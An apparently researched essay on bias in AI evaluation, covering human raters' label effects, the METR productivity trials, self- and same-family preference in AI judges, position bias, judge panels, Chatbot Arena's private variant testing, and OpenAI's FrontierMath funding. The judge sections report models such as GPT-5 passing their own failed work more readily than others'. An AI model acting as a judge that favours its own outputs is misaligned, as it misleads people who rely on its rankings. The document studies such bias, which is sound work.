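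It is unclear whether labels change what raters perceive or only what they are willing to report. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that nearly all label studies ask for opinions after people have taken in the material, so they cannot distinguish between the two. As with self-deceived auditors, paying raters for accuracy would help only if they are knowingly biasing their reports.

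These experiments are weak evidence about professional evaluators of AI, who already know that a machine produced the output. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, in which calling an Airbnb profile AI-written reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. When all the outputs come from AI, the developer's name is the label that could affect evaluators' judgments.

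The closest experiment on that question found little effect. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 US adults debate a chatbot that argued against their views on government surveillance or social media. Half were told it was an American model called DiscoveryAI and half that it was a Chinese model called ZhengheAI, but both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants had less trust in the Chinese model's character but no less in its competence. The label made no difference to how far they changed their minds, and tests for the absence of an effect mostly supported that conclusion.

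The companies in the experiment were fictional, however, so participants had no experience of their products or loyalty to them. Liu and colleagues also measured persuasion, and someone can be persuaded by a chatbot without rating it highly. Morabito and colleagues used real model names, but always compared models from the same company. No published experiment appears to have asked raters to score identical answers under the names of rival developers, such as OpenAI and Google. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and professional evaluators could take part using their normal rubrics.

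### What blinding removes

Blinding raters, or hiding from them which model or company produced an output, can reverse a ranking. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study of news articles in which readers rated computer-written versions as more credible when they did not know the source, but preferred articles with a human byline when they did know. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews similar results, including a study by Zhang and Gosline in which participants rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, though disclosing the source reduced the advantage.

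Surveys that name the product cannot separate its quality from its reputation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users about seven platforms and found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The three might be equally good, or people might have already settled on the chatbot they liked, so that each product was rated by users who preferred it.

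Some leaderboards therefore hide the models' names while people vote. Morabito and colleagues note that this works only if voters cannot recognise a model from its answers, and that a familiar style may still be easier to read. They suggest that researchers who cannot blind their raters should at least measure the raters' expectations and account for them in the analysis.

Blinding is practical when evaluators grade saved outputs. When Morabito and colleagues checked GPT-5's marks, their human raters scored 54 submissions per task without knowing the model or what the participant had read about it. Blinding is harder when an evaluator probes a model live, and an evaluator embedded at a company knows which company they are evaluating. Embedded evaluators could still send transcripts to a second grader who doesn't know which company's model produced them.

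Hiding a system's name from raters does not stop the wording of its answers from influencing them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, an early study using models that are now long out of date, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to sound either authoritative or unsure, without telling the raters. Paid raters looked for errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. The raters missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for confident answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The researchers' own checks were not blind, because they knew what they were testing, as they partly acknowledge.

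The same study casts some doubt on rubrics as a safeguard. Hosking and colleagues gave raters a checklist of ten yes-or-no errors and occasionally showed them an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say it contained factual errors or contradicted itself, although neither depends on the question asked. Their bad first impression had apparently affected their other ratings. Hosking and colleagues thought that precise instructions, worked examples and trained raters would reduce the problem. Professionals often have all three, but the study did not test whether they are enough.

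Since 2023, researchers have found that raters' beliefs also bias their judgments. Morabito and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) on people's poorly calibrated confidence in AI answers, and by Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) on expectation cues that bias both people and language models. Together with the label experiments, this work shows that human preference is a less direct measure of quality than Hosking and colleagues' results alone suggested. An assertive answer from a model with a good reputation could benefit from both its tone and the model's reputation.

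### Attachment to a familiar model

The best-known case of people preferring a model they already used is GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that it had been ChatGPT's default for longer than any other model in its comparison, which leaves out the original model that may have been the default for longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after users objected. The company acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to move their work. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

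Several studies examine what users wrote about the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), people describe spending time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building routines around it, and they found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex professional work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments just after the switch. Some users mourned a lost friend, while others compared performance, including one who thought the new model was better at some tasks and behind its competitors at others. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked opinion on Reddit around several releases and found a backlash after GPT-5 and then a recovery. One user who wanted critiques of fiction said that GPT-4o had picked up symbolism without prompting, and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read the story.

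These posts show that the preference was real and strong, but not what caused it. GPT-5 may have been worse for these users. Their prompts may have suited GPT-4o, in which case switching had a real drawback that a newcomer would not face. They may also have mistaken familiarity for quality. Satisfied users had less reason to post.

Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o called its successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says that no published study had tested such claims. It compared generations of GPT models in a clinical assessment and, as its title indicates, did not find that empathy had changed. If empathy stayed the same, users were reacting to something else, but an assessment of the models cannot establish whether it was their familiarity with GPT-4o.

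In a direct test, long-standing GPT-4o users and newcomers would compare answers from both models with the names hidden. Randomly assigning which model people become familiar with would be better, since people who choose a model may have liked its style from the start. Neither experiment appears to have been done with any model, so the claim that prior exposure to a specific model biases its evaluators is still an inference from general psychology and user complaints.

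Professional evaluators may have a similar problem even if they feel no affection for the model. A team that has tested four generations of one developer's models has prompts, scripts and habits that suit those models. A rival's model tested the same way may look weaker than it is. Detailed rubrics would not correct this, because evaluators apply them to outputs that the prompts have already affected.

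### Skilled people judging a tool they use

A randomised trial by METR comes closest to testing experts' judgment of AI in their own field. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

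| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The measured slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers logged their own time on each task, with screen recordings as a check, yet they still believed afterward that AI had sped them up. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

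These programmers made a large error despite knowing the work well and using the tools for hours. Their belief afterwards stayed close to their forecast, which is consistent with an expectation effect. But the trial did not vary what they expected, and other explanations are possible. For example, some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. Unlike professional evaluators, the programmers were judging their own productivity and did not have to defend a finding. Professional evaluators can also keep running totals and compare them before reaching a conclusion, which would have exposed the mistake here.

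The trial also has a little evidence on prior exposure. The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount as the others, and programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons measure how fast people worked, not how accurately they judged the tool.

A trial of sixteen people working with early-2025 models cannot show how AI affects programming in general. In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said people's poor estimates of the speedup were a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more widely.

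The follow-up supports that caution. In February, METR (2026) reported on 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who had completed more than 800 tasks with newer tools. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks programmers probably did work faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data an unreliable guide to how much.

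Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The study therefore lost some of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so its estimates are probably too low. Any experiment on prior exposure could have the same problem, because the people most attached to a model may refuse to give it up for a comparison.

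The follow-up did not produce a new, reliable comparison between perceived and measured speed. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, they gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group it examined. METR thinks this is probably because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too far or may do work in which AI helps less. The survey didn't measure what anyone produced, so it can't show which explanation is right, but it would be useful to know whether warning people about a bias is enough to reduce it.

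Self-reports of this kind already feed into judgments of frontier models. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards, which are Anthropic's published reports on new models, have included surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. Fewer than 20 people answered for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 for a later model, Mythos. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead, since they may be less biased than the people using the tools. They may be, but in the 2025 trial the outside experts, who stood to earn $50 or more for an accurate forecast, were further from the truth than the programmers.

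## Measurements of AI judges that favour their own kind

An AI judge is a language model instructed to assess one or more answers to a question. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or decide whether an answer meets each item on a checklist. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval 2.0 combine these verdicts to rank models, and developers use AI judges to choose training examples and provide the rewards used to train new models. A judge's bias can therefore affect what later models learn as well as how they rank. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of a loop in which models get better at satisfying their own preferences instead of at the task.

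AI judges are easier to study than human raters because researchers can rerun thousands of comparisons and change one thing at a time. Most of this work concerns self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers, or same-family preference, in which it favours answers from related models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential early results. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models could recognise news summaries they had written, and favoured them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured significant self-preference in GPT-4 and found that judges rated highly predictable text more favourably than people did. Many such findings are hard to interpret, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

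### Separating bias from quality

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, study this problem using four families of models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended English prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so it could only favour those of a related model. The researchers dropped a fifth family, Falcon, under a rule they had set in advance, because its judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time.

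In each comparison the winner gets 1 point and the loser 0, or each gets half a point for a tie. Let P(j,c) be the average score that the judge from family j gives to answers from family c. Awuni and colleagues break it into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

The overall average is μ, a_j is the general generosity of judge j, and b_c is the strength of candidate family c as rated by the whole panel. The remainder, γ_jc, is the extra support that judge j gives family c. Same-family preference is γ_ff, the value of γ when the judge and the candidate both come from family f.

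Each comparison splits exactly one point between two candidates, so a judge cannot give every candidate a high score. Each judge's average is 0.5, so μ is 0.5 and every a_j is zero. By definition, the b terms sum to zero across the four families, and the γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

The obvious way to look for bias is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Its own family gets 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. Since the b and γ terms sum to zero across the candidates, the other three must average 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

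(4/3) × (b_f + γ_ff)

This measure includes b_f, the candidate's quality, so a judge from a strong family will look biased even if γ_ff is zero, and a judge from a weak family may look fair when it is biased.

The remedy is to take one candidate family and compare its own judge with the other three judges. All four are judging the same answers, so b_f appears on both sides and cancels. The γ terms for one candidate also sum to zero across the judges, so the other three average −γ_ff/3, and the difference is

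(4/3) × γ_ff

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 on average and the other families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The other three judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, giving them 0.544, which is only 0.076 less than the Qwen judge gave them. The remaining 0.084 of the difference came from the strength of Qwen's answers. The Yi judge had a bias as large as the Qwen judge's, but it was hidden because Yi's answers were weak.

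| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from the other judges | Same judge, own family minus others | Same candidate, own judge minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Across the four families, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a related judge, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten was 1.09 points, though AlpacaEval's win rates measure something slightly different. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all 72 variants of the analysis gave positive estimates, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The models are fairly old, and the study did not cover mathematics or code.

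Even with the candidate held fixed, Qwen's judge may favour Qwen's answers because it is better than the other judges at spotting their real merits, and this extra support would be counted as bias. Awuni and colleagues therefore asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher under rules set in advance, partly because that person's choices barely matched those of the other two. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a modest Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

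Adding the human verdict to the statistical model barely changed the same-family effect on the usable pairs (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). If judges favoured their own family only because of quality that people could see, the coefficient should have fallen. But the human labels were so noisy that this check could easily miss small differences in quality.

Ansari and colleagues applied the same principle to more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions that US doctors had submitted to a clinical search tool, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking that answer received from the other seven judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6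 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places.

How often a judge ranked its own answer above others was a poor guide to this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers best. Its bias was a more ordinary 0.97 places, measured as how much higher it ranked its own answer than the other judges did. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, yet its bias was still 0.32 places. The doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so Ansari and colleagues cannot yet say which judge's ranking was closest to an expert's.

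### Predictable text

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can therefore measure a text's familiarity to a judge directly, by checking how well the judge would have predicted it. This measure is a rough counterpart to fluency in people.

Awuni and colleagues calculated how probable each judge found the first 400 characters of each answer. On a typical token, judges gave a probability of about 50% to text from their own family and about 25% to text from other families. Judges also gave more support to the answers they found more predictable. A shared family raised the odds of support by about 35% before accounting for predictability and by about 12% afterwards. The coefficient for shared family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

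This result does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because adding a variable to this type of model can change the other coefficients even when that variable is not the mechanism. Shared training might separately make a related model's text both easier to predict and more appealing. Predictable text may also have merits that the judge is right to reward. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality, which Awuni and colleagues did not do.

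Other results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how predictable each judge found them. Even in the most predictable quarter, judges on a coding test were 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own work as in the work of unrelated models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined why many judges prefer answers in English. Predictability had only a weak to moderate correlation with the preference of the judge studied most closely. That judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the difference in predictability was the same.

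A judge might also recognise its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked judges to guess which outputs were theirs. On the coding test, judges favoured their own outputs only when they recognised them. Recognition may not cause the preference, since a distinctive style could lead to both.

Telling AI judges which model wrote each answer seems to have little effect on self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the model that wrote it, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding the names can change how people rank answers, but it would not have reduced the bias here, because the AI judges were responding to something in the answers themselves.

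### When the judge's own answer really is better

The strongest evidence that self-preference can be justified comes from questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that were better at the tasks preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics question was correct and the largest Qwen model chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

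When the same model's solution was incorrect and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose exactly one solution is correct in each of 100 cases, and it is the model's own in 96 of them. If the model chooses its own solution in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, over 96% of its votes for itself will be correct. The 86% matters more to an evaluator trying to find a strong model's rare failures.

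Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this figure may be weak evidence of self-preference. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less the judge supported the replacement. This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. In about half of their experiments, the remainder was not statistically significant.

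A repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summarisation tests found the opposite of self-preference. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's, although these comparisons used only 59 and 104 examples. Some self-preference remained on other tests. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 23 points more support than other models' wrong answers.

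Roytburg and colleagues test whether a judge treats its own mistakes differently from similar mistakes by others, while Awuni and colleagues test whether the result depends on which judge is used. A judge that treats a false statement as true will approve it in any answer, and so pass the first test. But it will also make that statement in its own answers, and so rate them more highly than a better-informed judge would. The ranking misleads people who rely on it whether the cause is the judge's error or favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues' control could subtract some same-family preference along with the confusion if the replacement answer comes from a model in the judge's family.

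Precise marking criteria do not eliminate the bias. Pombal and colleagues measured how often judges passed failed work on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a reply without commas or a program that passes a set of tests. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct and it rarely passed other models' failures. The gap also shrank when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, and disappeared in the easiest group. On the simpler writing instructions, most of the twelve judges showed a small bias, but it was statistically significant for only two.

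Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with thousands of marking criteria, many of them subjective. GPT-5 gave itself a relative advantage of 4 to 5 points out of 100. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the judgments with, so they used the majority view of five models from different families. The Llama judges showed no preference for their own family.

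*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human preferences in seven languages, and its results suggest that bias depends on both the judge and what it is judging. In nine of the twelve pairings, the judge favoured a related model by 5 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers but was biased against those of the older GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The average bias was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety, but people had called 95% of the safety comparisons a tie, so there was little chance to detect a preference.

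*CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, checked whether its frontier judges gave their own model family a lower failure rate than other families, and found no strong pattern of self-preference. Differences in quality between families can hide a bias in this comparison, as they did for Yi.

### Similar models and shared training data

Keeping a model from judging itself is a common precaution, but a judge can have much in common with a model from another company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models' answers coincide beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

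similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers they give and how confident they are.

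Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them. Accuracy explained some of this, since strong judges tend to resemble strong models, but the relation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

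This can happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will tend to approve mistakes it would make itself. Shared assumptions among human evaluators could have the same effect. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which would make an independent AI judge harder to find as models improve.

Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated, an effect called preference leakage. For example, a company might train its model on answers written by a rival's model, which later judges the result. The candidate has then learned from text in the judge's style, but a list of developers' names would not reveal the connection. Someone choosing a judge would need to know where the candidate's training data came from, and companies may not disclose that.

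### The order of the answers

Some judges favour whichever answer they see first. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and the figure for the Gemma judge was 78.8%.

Ordinary indecision cannot explain a figure that high. Suppose a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order. The chance that its two verdicts differ is

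2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q. The two verdicts name different winners if it picks the first answer both times or the second both times, which has a probability of

q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's 78.8% fits a q of about 0.88, so if this simple model is right, Gemma's verdicts depended far more on order than on content.

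Awuni and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it reversed when the answers were shown in the opposite order. This prevents a preference for the first position from helping either family, but it also discards any same-family preference in those comparisons. Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner both times, same-family preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 when reversals were counted as ties. The higher figure is not a better estimate, because the judges contributed very different numbers of consistent verdicts.

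Stronger judges are more consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. Mikhailov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, while the small Qwen2.5-7B did so only 31% of the time. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer. Order bias is the simplest of these biases to correct, though testing both orders takes twice as many judgements.

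### Panels of judges from different families

If each judge favours its own family, combining votes from judges of several families dilutes the bias. Suppose four judges from different families score a candidate, and only one belongs to the candidate's family. If that judge adds 6.7 points, the candidate's average rises by about 1.7. If every candidate has one judge from its own family on the panel, these advantages partly cancel. A model from a small developer with no judge on the panel would get no such advantage.

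Pombal and colleagues found a similar improvement in practice. On the coding tests, a majority vote of judges from five families was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, compared with 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. The same panel reduced the bias towards Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs from 1.8 to 1.3. On the writing instructions, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Bias survived the vote partly because judges from different families often passed the same faulty work.

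The make-up of the panel still affects which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel, which had one judge from each family, to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. They recommend reporting how results change with the panel and not letting one candidate's family dominate it.

Choosing judges from different companies does much less to reduce the errors that judges share. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, which was worth 2.2 independent ones, errors were on average only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different companies, and the closest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth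 to 1.9 independent judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult questions.

A panel of judges may be no more accurate than its best member. Across Kohli's three main datasets, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the majority vote. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges were not independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a vote of their five best judges did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Those five agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28).

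Verga and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that a panel of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli reconciles the results by noting that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with an average judge. That may be the relevant comparison for someone who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires a set of questions with trusted answers.

Adding people to the panel may help more than adding another company's model. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judgments, about twice as many as the nine AI judges provided. The estimate is somewhat too favourable to people, because a human majority also defined the right answers.

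## Records from leaderboards and developer-funded benchmarks

Public leaderboards and benchmarks show how developers and evaluators behave when money and reputations are at stake, and experiments on volunteers cannot reproduce those stakes. But these records rarely isolate a cause, because developers were not randomly assigned extra tests or early access to benchmark questions. Two well-documented cases from 2025 concern Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for.

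### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

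P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the chosen variant's score. To trace these tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Models can misidentify their makers, but the site's operators did not dispute the counts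 in their point-by-point reply.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they started investigating after one of their models seemed to appear in too few contests. Because they had a stake in the findings, the figures both sides accept are the most useful.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Large companies might therefore run more private tests simply because they build more models. Singh and colleagues suspect that smaller developers did not know they could do the same.

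The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out. But with a 95% margin of 21 points, the expected gain from reporting the best score among 27 identical copies is about 21 points. Arena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, though its scores were more precise because it used 3,000 votes for each.

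Developers would normally test variants that differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their results conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. It adds that helping a developer find a better model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

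The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose twenty variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest-scoring variant will beat a typical one by about 51 points, with less than 2 of those points due to measurement error.

The model version that wins more votes may not be the one people use. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised to appeal to human voters. The operators then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

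### Unequal access to data

Testing also gives developers data, because the site sends users' prompts to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that the study put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8% and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the published paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

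The researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data to see how much it might help. Raising the data's share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on this data can help with similar questions, but not how much it would raise a model's leaderboard rank or whether any large developer trained on the data in this way.

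### New rules and new owners

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts some of them.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant submitted | Developers get private results and can withdraw unreleased variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, with no stated number |
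| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose contests that most reduce uncertainty | Usually an equal chance for every public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

The last change addresses the finding that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired. Arena now also labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes. In 2025 it had proposed a threshold of 2,000. If the earlier votes still count, new votes reduce any overstatement due to luck but don't eliminate it. For example, an overstatement of 11 points based on 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after another 2,000.

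By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also required developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4, but it does not stop developers from testing many variants and releasing the most popular.

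The site became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October.

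Arena thus earns money from companies whose models it ranks, much as an auditor does when the audited company pays. Its chief executive acknowledges that the revenue depends on use and does not recur automatically, so a dissatisfied developer could buy less. The public casts the votes, which limits how much staff could favour a customer, but staff still decide which models appear, how often, and how to calculate the scores. None of these accounts contains evidence that a payment changed a ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which would help outsiders check for this.

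Arena's records also include a rare measurement of something close to familiarity bias. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into contests partway through. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, models did better when they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Users may have grown used to that company's style or liked it from the start, or its models may have been better at continuing one another's work. Arena added a term to its scoring model to remove the advantage, but did not report the size of the advantage in the changelog.

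### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. Over 60 mathematicians had written its problems, which Epoch kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3, its newest model, had solved more than 25% of them, while no other model had passed 2%. Epoch's paper on the benchmark first acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection.

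Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. For those, it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked before the benchmark's November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

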